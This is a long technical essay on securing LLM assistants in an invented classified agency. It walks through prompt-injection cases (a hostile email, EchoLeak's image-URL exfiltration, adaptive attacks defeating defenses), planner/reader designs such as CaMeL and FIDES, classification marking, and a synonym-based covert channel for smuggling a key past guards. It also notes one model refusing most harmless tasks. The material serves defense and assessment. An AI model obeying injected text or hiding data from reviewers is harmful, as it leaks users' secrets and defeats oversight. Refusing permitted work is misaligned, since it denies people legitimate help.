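Databases had a similar weakness. A careless program would paste a customer's name into a database command, so an attacker could type a command instead of a name and the database would run it. Well-written programs now send the command and the name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command, even if it contains one.

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the analyst's question and the retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens. Developers add special tokens that mark where each kind of text begins, and they train models to give the operator and the user priority over anything in a document. This training makes the model less likely to follow an order in a retrieved email, but it can't rule that out, because the markers are tokens like any others and the same weights process everything.

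An attacker looks for wording that makes a hostile sentence seem like part of the job. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario from a public contest in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. A marketing message in the inbox tells the assistant to mark a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

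### Three conditions for theft

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal secrets through an agent, which the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta": the agent can reach private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can send data out. If one of them is missing, an injected instruction can still do damage, but it can't send a secret to an outsider.

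EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. Copilot answers questions from a user's mail and files, and anyone could send the user an email containing hostile instructions. When the user later asked about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email into its context alongside internal documents. The instructions told the model to write the most sensitive information it could find into the web address of an image. The user's browser fetched the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker's server without the user clicking on anything.

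Microsoft had defenses at several of these points. Its filter for injected instructions missed an email that read like advice to a human, and the attack got around the limits on outside links and images, partly by going through Microsoft's own services. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers, so customers had nothing to install. It reported no sign that anyone had used the flaw against them. Copilot still reads mail from strangers alongside internal files because customers want it to.

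The assistant in the invented agency also meets the first two conditions by design. The software could remove the third whenever the second holds, by refusing to send or change anything for the rest of a session once untrusted text enters the context. But if a fifth of the agency's documents came from outside, about 89% of sessions that used ten randomly chosen documents would include at least one outside document, and the assistant would lose its mail and folder tools in those sessions.

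Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft tested a remedy like this in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, chat, banking and travel programs, with attacks planted in the data. The remedy stopped every attack, but it cut an ordinary agent's success rate from 75% to 37% on the office tasks and from 93% to 20% on the chat tasks.

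### Filters and trained resistance

Most vendors try to make untrusted text less dangerous by filtering it, marking it as untrusted in the prompt, or training the model on examples of attacks. These defenses often score close to perfect in published tests, largely because the testers used a fixed list of known attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defenses against attackers who adapt. Programs wrote candidate attacks, scored the results and revised the best ones, while more than 500 people tried by hand in an online contest. Most of the defenses failed over 90% of the time, though most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

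Two of these defenses work through the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defenses. An automated search for attacks raised the success rate above 95% for both, and the human participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. One successful attack presented the hostile actions as steps in a credential check that company policy supposedly required before the agent could continue with the user's request. Repeating the request did not help, because the attack made those actions seem necessary to fulfill it.

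In a contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran in late 2025, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attempt generally counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply concealed it. About 3.2% of attempts succeeded, and no model resisted them all. New successes arrived at a steady rate throughout, which suggests that the attackers weren't running out of ideas. However, the attackers had advantages that a stranger would lack, since they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger.

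The organizers have repeated the contest with newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026. Some newer models have also been run on a fixed test. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues ran 949 attacks on each of five models, using a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work.

| Model | Test | Attempts on the model | Success rate |
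|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Contest | About 21,000 (average for all 13 models) | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Contest | About 21,000 (average for all 13 models) | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Fixed attacks | 949 | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attacks | 949 | 24.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Fixed attacks | 949 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Fixed attacks | 949 | 0.0% |

The two tests measure different things. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in the contest partly because many contestants were amateurs and the attack usually had to stay hidden. Claude Fable 5's low rate may partly reflect caution, since it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the same benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result of no successful attacks in 949 trials as immunity. Even for these particular attacks, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%.

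A low attack success rate protects a system only if the attacker gets few attempts. If attempts succeed or fail independently, an attacker with an 8.5% success rate per attempt has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. At 0.5%, that takes 139 attempts, which cost almost nothing to send by email.

### Whether anyone can fix the flaw

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, an older attack on databases, because a language model has no boundary between instructions and data. It said the flaw may never be fully fixed. It advised builders to assume that an attacker can confuse the model, to limit what a confused model can do, and to avoid using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

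There is good evidence that fewer attacks will work as models improve, but this doesn't meet the NCSC's objection, because an authorizing official still can't name a kind of sentence that the model will never obey. Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection out of their study partly because they think recent models have had success in containing it. They cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol had a sixth as many prompt-injection failures as a production model from four months earlier. The table also shows an improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5.

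The other reply is to accept the NCSC's view of the model and build the missing boundary outside it. If hostile text never reaches the part of the system that chooses actions, the system can tolerate a model that is easily tricked. This is close to what the NCSC recommends, and it gives an assessor something definite to test.

### Planning before reading

Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A planner receives the user's request and chooses the actions, but never processes untrusted text. A reader processes the untrusted text but has no tools, so a hostile instruction in that text can change only the reader's output.

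CaMeL, which researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2025, implements this idea. Its planner writes a short Python program before the system reads anything. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and stores each tool's result in a variable that the planner never sees. The interpreter also tracks where each value came from and who may receive it, and can check both before it lets a tool run. These checks are information-flow control, and they apply Denning's rule for mixtures and Biba's trustworthiness labels.

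Three related designs divide the work slightly differently.

| Design | What the planner sees | When the software checks labels |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL (2025) | The request and the list of tools | Before each tool call, as the program runs |
| FIDES (2025) | The request, the tools, and results that don't make the session less trusted | Before each tool call |
| ACE (2025) | The request alone | Before the plan runs |
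| SPA (2026) | The request, the tools, and descriptions of earlier results | Before the plan runs |

FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, chooses one action at a time, so it can respond to what it finds. It hides each untrusted result behind a variable name. Sometimes the next action depends on a hidden result, as when a user says "if anyone has asked for a meeting, book it". FIDES can then have the reader answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, and show the planner only that answer. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can't use a yes or no to give the planner an instruction.

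*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) protects against hostile developers who hide instructions in the tool descriptions that a planner normally reads. ACE's planner writes an abstract plan from the request alone, and other software then matches each step to an installed tool. ACE blocked every attack in a standard benchmark. But when Girrens and Wang added a similar mode to SPA, about three-quarters of the trials ended because the software couldn't match the tools in the plan to installed ones. The invented agency can skip this precaution if its own administrators write or inspect every tool.

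SPA's main addition concerns memory. An assistant that stores an attacker's text on Monday may use it on Tuesday, when the user says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA saves each result with its label and shows later planners only a description of it. If a new plan retrieves the result itself, the label comes with it.

### One request through the checks

Suppose the agency gives its assistant tools for searching documents and sending mail inside the Secret network. An analyst who belongs to compartment K asks it to summarize the latest reports on a freighter and mail the summary to the contact officer whom the reports name. The planner writes this program:

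```
reports = search("latest reports on the freighter")
summary = reader("summarize", reports)
contact = reader("find the contact officer's address", reports)
send_mail(to = contact, body = summary)
```

The search returns ten passages. Two come from compartment documents and one from a captured email. In the email, the attacker has written that the contact officer is the harbor liaison list and has told the assistant to save a copy of everything in a shared folder. The list is real and has 40 members on the Secret network, 35 of whom are outside the compartment.

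The software labels each value as the program runs:

| Value | Who may read it | Trusted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst's request | All 2,000 analysts | Yes | The analyst typed it |
| reports | The 200 insiders | No | Two passages from K, one from a captured email |
| summary | The 200 insiders | No | The reader made it from the reports |
| contact | The 200 insiders | No | The reader found it in the reports |

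The reader sees the order to save a copy, but it has no tools and the program contains no step that writes to a folder, so nothing happens. The mail step is more dangerous because the analyst really did ask for it. Before sending, the software applies two rules of the kind that Costa and colleagues use:

$$\text{send} \iff \text{trusted}(\text{to}) \;\wedge\; \text{members}(\text{to}) \subseteq \text{readers}(\text{body})$$

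The address must come from a trusted source, and everyone who would receive the message must be allowed to read it. The message fails both requirements because the address came from a captured email and 35 recipients don't belong to K. The software blocks it and writes a log entry. SPA would have rejected the plan before the search ran, because the plan takes an address from a source that may be untrusted.

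If the analyst had typed the address of a section chief who belongs to K, the same message would have gone out. FIDES can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted body, which makes it much more useful than a system that blocks all mail after reading something from outside.

The trust rule would also have blocked a genuine contact officer's address if it came from the captured email. The software can show the analyst the address and ask for confirmation, so that trusting it is a deliberate decision. Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of such requests when they see many of them, so the agency should keep them rare. The confirmation should affect only the trust rule. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) proved in *The LLMbda Calculus* that, in their own system, trusting a value this way leaves the secrecy guarantee intact. An analyst who confirmed the harbor liaison list by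 mistake would then still be unable to send it compartment text.

### What enforcement costs

Researchers have tested most of these designs on AgentDojo, both with and without label checks. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on only the banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, Randori, whose checks are always on.

| System and model | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on | Successful attacks, checks off | Successful attacks, checks on |
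|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 61% | 50% | 21 | 0 |
| SPA, GPT-5.4 nano | 53% | 29% | 4 of 949 | 0 of 949 |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2, banking | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
| Randori, GPT-5.2, banking | Not applicable | 36 of 48 | Not applicable | 2 of 432 |

The zeros come from fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks should matter less here than they do against a filter, because the argument for these designs doesn't depend on guessing what attackers will write. The labels are a bigger worry, because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if an attack in the benchmark used it. Their zero therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a real agency won't know in advance which fields an attacker will use.

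Planning first provides most of the protection. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needs an action that the plan would never contain. For example, an attack that requires a money transfer fails if the user asked only for a summary of recent payments. Without label checks, SPA still let through only four attacks, all during a single banking task.

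Label checks stop most of what remains, but they also reject a lot of legitimate work. With checks on, SPA refused about 53% of plans in the single-request tests, typically because a tool that required trusted input would have received outside data. The agency can reduce these refusals by setting strict trust rules only for tools that send, delete or change something. A search that uses an untrusted ship name does little harm inside one installation. The secrecy rule should stay on for every tool that passes text to other people or systems.

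Even without label checks, agents complete fewer tasks when the planner must write its program before seeing the data. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without label rules lowered success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Ilia Shumailov, a co-author of that paper, also helped design CaMeL. Agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking lose more performance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write out the whole task before seeing the screen, with branches for everything that might appear. The leading models kept at most 57% of their normal performance.

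### What the guarantee leaves out

An attacker can still corrupt the content. In the freighter example, the captured email could cause the reader to leave a port visit out of the summary, or to write nothing. The message would still go to the right person with the right label. Software could mark the summary as partly based on untrusted text, but only an analyst who checks the sources would find the omission.

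An attacker can also choose among the actions that a plan allows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their example, the agent clicks on an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice because its plan includes a step for closing such notices. At the agency, an analyst might tell the assistant to alert the watch officer if any report mentions weapons and otherwise to file the reports. Anyone whose email gets into the collection could then trigger the alert by mentioning weapons.

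Users sometimes ask an agent to follow the instructions in a document. Both attacks that succeeded against Randori involved the same pairing of request and attack. The user asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file. When the planner could not trust a file in advance, the software blocked this attack, but the agent also completed fewer legitimate tasks. An agency could forbid users from asking the agent to "do what this document says" when the document came from outside.

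Leaks through a program's choices are harder to see. FIDES checks where data goes but not what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's actions, and it leaves out timing and packet sizes. CaMeL tracks choices as well, but Garby and colleagues found a gap. Suppose the secret is whether a compartment document names a certain ship:

```
listed = yes
flag = yes
if K names the ship:   flag = no
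if flag = yes:         listed = no
if listed = yes:       mail an outsider
```

If K names the ship, the third line sets the flag to "no" and gives it the compartment label. The fourth line then doesn't run, so "listed" keeps its value "yes" and its original label, and the mail goes out. If K doesn't name the ship, the fourth line changes "listed" to "no" and nothing goes out. The outsider learns the secret either way, yet no value with a compartment label reaches the mail tool. An honest planner is unlikely to write this by accident, so the gap matters mainly if the accreditor doesn't trust the planner or the person who gives it requests. Garby and colleagues closed such gaps in their own system with a computer-checked proof of noninterference, the property that outsiders see nothing that depends on what insiders know. The proof covers the software that runs the plans, but it still allows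 leaks where an outsider learns something from whether a program finishes.

Agents protected by CaMeL can lose that protection when they give work to other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three such agents and asked them to send a coworker a summary of some job applications. The database contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The first two agents correctly treated this as data. But the coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the outside email to its plan. The researchers fixed this by giving agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving planner can't read. This reduced successful attacks from 0.2% to none. An accreditor should therefore ask for a diagram of every place where one agent's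 output becomes another's instructions.

All of these designs trust the user's request and the administrators' labels, so they don't protect against a disloyal insider or a wrong label. For example, if the indexing job marks captured mail as the agency's own work, the system will treat the harbor liaison list as a trusted address without warning anyone.

### What a disconnected network removes

EchoLeak would fail on the invented agency's Secret network, because a browser there can't fetch an image from an attacker's server. Disconnection also takes away the attacker's feedback. The attackers that Nasr and colleagues describe improved their wording by watching what the system did, but whoever wrote a captured email never learns whether the assistant obeyed it. The lack of feedback protects the agency less if it runs a model whose weights anyone can download, because the attacker can practice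 on an identical copy. The agency should at least keep its choice of model and its standing instructions out of public documents.

Hostile documents still enter the network because its purpose is to receive documents from outside. A scanner at the transfer point looks for malicious programs and forbidden file types, so it doesn't catch hostile instructions written as ordinary text in an email.

Hostile instructions can also come from people on the network. The separate installation for compartment insiders doesn't solve this problem, because its collection includes the plain Secret documents, and outsiders wrote many of them. An outsider who wants to know about the compartment could add a paragraph to an ordinary report that tells any assistant summarizing it to save a copy of its work in a shared folder. Costa and colleagues describe a label that lists everyone who could have written a piece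 of text. Text that mixes several sources gets their combined list. Under this scheme, the insiders' installation should treat a report that all 2,000 analysts can edit as untrusted, even though it carries the agency's letterhead.

Secrets can leak through ordinary channels such as mail, shared folders, calendar invitations and any guard that passes files to another network. If a guard copies a folder to an ally every night, an instruction in a captured email could cause the model to put a compartment summary in that folder, sending it abroad without any internet connection. Watching the chat window won't catch this. In one attack that Shim and colleagues tested, the request arrives through one channel and the disclosure leaves through another, so checking either conversation alone finds nothing wrong. Their check on outgoing messages covers every write and share on any channel. On live Gmail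 and Notion accounts, it reduced the leak rate of the list-tidying attack from 34.7% to zero.

The agency can also use a simpler protection. The insiders' assistant runs under a network account, and administrators can block that account from writing anywhere outsiders can read and from sending mail outside the compartment. This rule needs no labels inside the assistant, and it holds even if the planner, the reader and the label checks all fail. An assessor can test it in an afternoon by logging in with that account and trying to save a file where outsiders could read it.

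## Marking and releasing what the model writes

Administrators can stop the insiders' assistant from sending anything out of the compartment, but they can't stop analysts from copying its answers into reports, briefings and mail. Each of those documents needs a correct label before anyone else reads it. American rules make a named person responsible for the label, and they work only if that person knows where every paragraph came from.

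### How a new document gets its marks

Original classification is an official's first decision to classify information. Derivative classification carries that decision forward when someone reuses the information in a new document. ISOO's binding directive, part 2001 of eCFR's *Title 32*, allows the marks to be taken from the source documents or from a classification guide. A guide, approved by an official with original classification authority, lists which facts about a subject are classified, at what level and until when. For example, it might list a radar's existence as unclassified and its range as Secret until 2040.

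An analyst who writes a one-page report from several documents has to do the following:

1. Mark each paragraph with its own level, such as (S) for Secret or (U) for unclassified.
2. Mark the whole report with the highest level of any paragraph.
3. Put their own name and position, or a personal identifier, on the "Classified By" line.
4. Name the source on the "Derived From" line, or write "Multiple Sources" and attach a list.
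5. Copy the latest expiry date among the sources to the "Declassify On" line. If a source has none, the analyst counts 25 years from that source's own date.

The software around an assistant could do much of the marking, because it can record which passages it put into the context. It could attach the list of sources, find the highest classification level and pick the latest expiry date. A single passage can extend the date for the whole answer, just as it can raise the level. If nine passages expire by 2036 and the tenth comes from a 2014 report with no expiry date, the answer stays classified until 2039, 25 years after the report. A passage that would identify a human source brings in a special exemption that overrides any ordinary date.

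Software can't mark paragraphs reliably, because any passage in the context may have influenced any sentence. The safe fallback is to give every paragraph the label of the whole answer. This caution is permissible in a draft, but it defeats the purpose of paragraph marks, which is to let people reuse the unclassified parts.

Under the directive, the mark on a link in a citation depends on the link's own text, whatever the classification of the document it leads to. A link that uses the document's title may reveal classified information, which a label such as "document 4417" would not.

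### Who classifies what a model writes

The directive requires every derivatively classified document to identify the person who applied the marks. A model isn't a person and has no position to list. ISOO's 2026 notice applies all the existing rules to AI systems but doesn't specify who counts as the classifier of text that a model writes, so agencies have to decide.

According to the eCFR, contractors make a derivative classification decision when they "incorporate, paraphrase, restate, or generate in new form" classified information, but not when they simply copy it. An assistant that displays an exact passage has therefore only copied it, and the passage can keep its existing mark. A paraphrase is new material, so it needs a new classification decision.

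The closest rule for marking a model's answers is one that ISOO wrote for databases. It covers pages that a system assembles on request, whose classification depends on the query. If the system can determine the actual marks, it should display them. Otherwise it should mark the page at the highest level in the database and warn that nobody may use it as a source for derivative classification. Applied to an assistant, this rule would mean that nobody classifies an answer when it appears on the screen. An analyst who copies the answer into a document would become the classifier and would have to take the marks from the underlying documents or a classification guide.

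This settles the legal question better than the practical one, because the analyst now signs for text they didn't write, based on documents they may never have opened. An analyst who reuses three answers a day, each built on ten documents, would have thirty documents to check, and most people won't do it. The assistant should at least show the source passages and their marks beside the answer, so that the analyst can check them quickly without looking up each document.

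The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) lets people mark drafts and other working papers with only a date and the highest classification they contain, until someone releases them outside the originating office, files them permanently or keeps them for more than 180 days. A saved conversation looks much like a working paper, and in the invented deployment it lasts until the analyst deletes it. Automatic deletion at 180 days would prevent conversations from being kept past that limit without full markings.

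The agency should also keep unsigned answers out of the document collection. If the nightly indexing job picks them up, the model will base later answers on text that the directive bars as a source, and no one will be able to trace those answers back to an original decision.

### Three ways to choose the mark

An agency can stamp each answer with the join of its sources' labels, let a model judge the content, or have a person decide. All three methods produce errors, but they differ in how often they mark answers too high or too low. Suppose the insiders' assistant writes 1,000 answers a day with a compartment passage in the context, and 300 of them contain compartment information. Suppose the model correctly judges 95% of the answers that contain it and 95% of those that don't, while human reviewers miss 1% of the former, over-mark 10% of the latter and spend five minutes on each answer.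 These rates are invented, but the overall pattern of the results doesn't depend much on them.

| Method | Secrets marked too low | Other answers marked too high | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join of all sources | 0 | 700 | None |
| Model's judgment | 15 | 35 | None |
| Human decision | 3 | 70 | 83 hours a day |

The model makes the fewest mistakes overall, and a vendor could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. But it marks 15 compartment answers a day too low, or 3,750 a year, and readers would handle each of them as plain Secret. A wrong mark doesn't change the information's classification, so the agency would have to find and correct every copy. The errors may also not be random, because the model reads the text it is judging. If that text includes a captured email, the email's author could influence the mark.

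The join's figure of zero holds only if the documents are tagged correctly, and it leaves out secrets that emerge from combining harmless sources, discussed below. Still, the join is the right default, because its mistakes waste time rather than leak secrets. A person then needs to review only the 100 or so answers that insiders want to share each day, which takes one reviewer about a working day.

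About 30 of the 100 answers would contain compartment information, and a model that highlights suspicious sentences for that reviewer would pass one or two of them as clean. A reviewer who has learned that the model is nearly always right will tend to release those, so it is better to show the model's highlights after the reviewer has recorded their own judgment.

Analysts who think a mark is too strict may formally challenge it, and the agency has 60 days to give an initial written response. They are unlikely to do that for a routine paragraph, such as one about port schedules. The regulation that sets this deadline also encourages informal questions, which are the only kind of challenge that would work given how much the model writes.

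### The Pentagon's pilot

The Defense Department is about to test AI on this work. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small-scale deployment within six months in an October 5 memo. It will use the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), which the memo describes as a suite of AI-aided tools. If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. Federal News Network also covered the rollout in late November, in *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

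In a public notice, the Air Force said that hundreds of officials were classifying information with old software, that error rates were high and over-classification was frequent, and that about 140 million paper pages were backlogged. It is unclear how finished ACME is. IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* reports that the notice went out on August 28 and gave vendors one week to show that they had mature technology for the job. Five weeks later, the memo treated ACME as a system the Air Force had already created.

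A single reference could help assistants even if the AI part disappoints. Software could look up an entry such as "radar range: Secret until 2040", which is a better guide than a model's impression of how secret a sentence sounds. But one wrong entry would spread to every document that relies on it. Under the White House's order, only designated officials hold original classification authority, so a program may draft an entry but one of those officials must approve it.

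IC News's account of the notice gives no minimum accuracy for products, and Lawrence reports no error rates for ACME. An official who wants to rely on the pilot should ask how often the system marks too low, how often it marks too high, and how the testers decided which marks were correct. If 10% of the existing human marks are wrong, a perfect system would score only 90% against them. Several experts marking the same documents independently would produce a better answer key.

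Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a research group, told Lawrence that most information isn't sensitive enough for a wrong mark to matter much. He also worried that AI could produce wrong marks faster, and that adversaries could piece together secrets from fragments the department had correctly released.

### Harmless pieces that make a secret

Database researchers have studied Wallin's last worry since the 1970s as the inference problem. Suppose a personnel database doesn't show anyone's salary but calculates averages. A user asks for the average salary of an office of ten people, then for the average of the nine who aren't the director, and works out the director's pay by subtraction. Refusing questions about small groups doesn't prevent this, because neither group is small. Dorothy Denning and two colleagues showed in 1979 that users could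 get around such limits by padding their questions with extra people.

Aggregating documents can reveal a secret even when each document is harmless by itself. In January 2018, people noticed that a public map combining individual exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases in places where hardly anyone else used the app.

The Code of Federal Regulations covers this case, but its rules work only if someone notices that a combination of unclassified items may be classified. A person may classify the compilation if existing guidance already covers the combination. If the combination reveals something new, the person must refer it to an official with original classification authority. Each paragraph keeps its (U) marking, the document as a whole carries the higher marking, and the document must explain when the pieces are classified together and when they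 aren't.

Attackers, too, used to find it hard to notice connections between documents, and that protected many secrets. The invented agency's 98,000 plain Secret documents form about 4.8 billion pairs. An analyst who reads 50 documents a day for a year gets through 12,500 of them and so sees both documents in about 1.6% of the pairs. An assistant's index finds related passages wherever they are filed, so the assistant doesn't need to look at every pair. It might put a tugboat schedule, a catering order for 300 people and a notice closing a fishing ground into one context because all three mention the same bay in the same week. If the analyst asks what is going on there, the model may well answer that someone is preparing a submarine trial.

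If the trial belongs to compartment K, an outsider has learned a compartment secret from documents they were entitled to read. The permission check worked, and the join of the sources' labels is Secret, with no compartment. No canary appeared, because the model copied nothing from the compartment.

Guides can list the few combinations that somebody has thought of, and the retrieval software could then refuse to supply, say, the tug schedule and the closure notice together. To catch others, the agency can copy the general assistant's answers to outsiders into the insiders' installation every night, since information is allowed to flow toward a stricter label. A model there compares the answers with the compartment's documents and flags the close ones for an insider to read. If outsiders get 18,000 answers a day and the model flags one in 1,000, an insider has 18 to read each day.

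Blocking such answers before the outsider sees them would be a mistake, because a refusal would confirm the outsider's guess. The insiders should fix the cause afterwards, by reclassifying the tug schedule or having an official admit the analyst who worked it out.

### What a guard can check

A guard between two networks is officially called a cross-domain solution. Smith (2025), in *New DISA System Secures Cross-Domain Data Transfer*, reported that the Defense Information Systems Agency had cleared an Amazon product of this kind for its software developers, to move data between impact levels 5 and 6. Moving files down from the classified side is much harder than moving them up, because it requires keeping secrets in, while moving them up mainly requires keeping malicious software out.

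Guards can use three sorts of check:

- **Fixed formats.** A ship's position report might have four fields: an identifier, a latitude, a longitude and a time. The guard checks that each value is in range, then writes a fresh message from the values, so nothing else in the original file gets through.
- **Word lists.** The guard searches for classification marks, code names and other forbidden terms, and stops any file that contains one.
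- **Human review.** A trained person reads the file and approves its release.

Free text has no fields to check. A word list that blocks "northern radar project" will let through "the new station up north", and a language model routinely paraphrases, even without hostile intent. Holtzman and West's stories pointed a reader to a secret word without containing it. A human reviewer can catch a paraphrase but can't see a message hidden in the choice of words.

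### How much a 500-word answer can hide

Suppose someone has tampered with the program that runs the model, and the program wants to smuggle out an encryption key. At every tenth word it picks one of two synonyms, "large" for a 0 or "big" for a 1. An accomplice who knows the list of pairs reads the key back from an answer that looks entirely ordinary. With $n$ such places and $m$ choices at each, the text hides

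$$n \log_2 m$$

bits. A 500-word answer has 50 places and two choices at each, so it hides 50 bits. Three answers hide 150, enough for a 128-bit key. With four synonyms to choose from at each place, two answers would do.

An attacker could inject an instruction telling the model to do this itself, though a model would probably make mistakes that a program wouldn't. Sending every bit three times to correct them raises the total to only 384 bits, or eight answers.

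The Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* of 1985, the source of the old grades from C2 to A1, included guidance on how fast a covert channel may run. Channels under one bit a second were acceptable in most settings, and those over 100 bits a second counted as high. The guidance also said that systems should be able to audit the use of storage channels faster than one bit in ten seconds. If a model writes 50 words a second and makes five synonym choices among them, each carrying one bit, its channel runs at 5 bits a second. That is five times the acceptable rate and 50 times the auditing threshold, but a twentieth of the rate that counted as high.

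Those thresholds suit a channel that runs all day, but they can mislead an accreditor here. If only ten answers a day cross to the lower network, the channel averages one bit every three minutes, which is too slow for even the auditing rule to apply. It still carries 500 bits a day, or nearly four keys. For small, valuable secrets, the accreditor should limit the total number of bits that can cross, whatever the speed.

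A guard can strip invisible characters and odd spacing, which are easier places to hide information than synonyms. Having a separate model reword each answer would also scramble the synonym code, but not a code based on the order of the facts. The rewording model would have to be out of the attacker's reach.

### What may cross, and after which check

The safest output to send to a lower network is one with few possible values, provided that an official has decided that network may have the answer. The decision is needed because even a yes-or-no answer can reveal a secret, such as whether the compartment is watching a particular freighter.

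| Output | What it can hide | Check before it crosses |
|---|---|---|
| One of eight alert codes | 3 bits | The guard accepts only those codes, and only a few a day |
| A whole number from 0 to 999 | About 10 bits | The guard checks the range, and ordinary software recomputes the number from its sources where it can |
| A summary that a person writes | Little, if the writer chooses the words | A second person compares it with the classification guide |
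| A 500-word answer from the model | 50 bits or more, besides what it states openly | None is good enough without rewriting |

At four alert codes a day, smuggling out a 128-bit key would take 11 days, and someone might notice the alert level changing so often. Numbers need rounding as well as range checks. If a ship's position is accurate to a tenth of a degree but the message gives five decimal places, each coordinate has four spare digits, which can hold 13 bits. Five position reports, with two coordinates each, could then carry the whole key.

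The human summary works only if the person writes it themselves. Someone who trims the model's draft keeps most of its word choices, so the writer should read the answer, close it, and write from their own understanding. The model can still influence which facts the writer remembers. The official should accept that risk openly, since the alternative is to release nothing. The second reader needs access to the compartment, because an outsider can't recognize its secrets.

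The insider can often avoid the downgrade by asking the general assistant instead, although the usual caution about compilation applies. The question goes into the general log, which administrators outside the compartment can read, so the insider should ask about all the freighters in the port, not just the one the compartment is watching.

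## Testing: what the results can and cannot show

An assessor can find out whether the agency's disks are encrypted by reading one setting, and the answer holds until someone changes it. No setting shows whether the assistant will obey a hostile instruction in a captured email, so the assessor can only send it a sample of such instructions, count how often it obeys, and infer how it will respond to the rest.

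### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers plant $n$ hostile documents and none of them works. If each document has the same chance $p$ of working, independently of the others, a clean result has probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that the result leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

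Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for drugs that caused no harm in a trial. Suppose 1,000 hostile documents reach the invented agency's collection each year.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still possible | Chance of at least one success in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 5% |

Testers therefore need about 58 clean trials for every hostile document they expect, if they want a 5% limit on the yearly risk.

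A clean result also can't distinguish a perfect system from a fairly good one. An assistant that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in how often they fail in service. At 18,000 questions a day, a 0.1% failure rate would produce 18 leaks a day, compared with about two at 0.01%.

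*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues against dismissing red-team tests. If a model gets through 299 trials without a failure, an official can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. The same kind of test shows almost nothing about rarer failures. Suppose an official thinks a model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 0.1% or 0.05%. After 520 prompts without a failure, the official should still think there is about a 44% chance that the higher rate is the true one.

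### When the attacker adapts

The rule of three assumes that the testers' documents resemble the ones that will arrive later. That is reasonable for accidents. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) similarly assumes that past queries represent future ones when it extrapolates from small tests to large deployments, and an agency can come close to meeting that condition by replaying its analysts' real questions. The assumption is a bad one for an attacker, who discards the documents that fail and keeps rewriting.

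The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared existing attacks on a 2024 Claude model with new attacks written for that model. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the best existing attack worked 11% of the time. Testers developed the new attacks using some of the tasks, then tried them on tasks they had set aside, where they worked 81% of the time.

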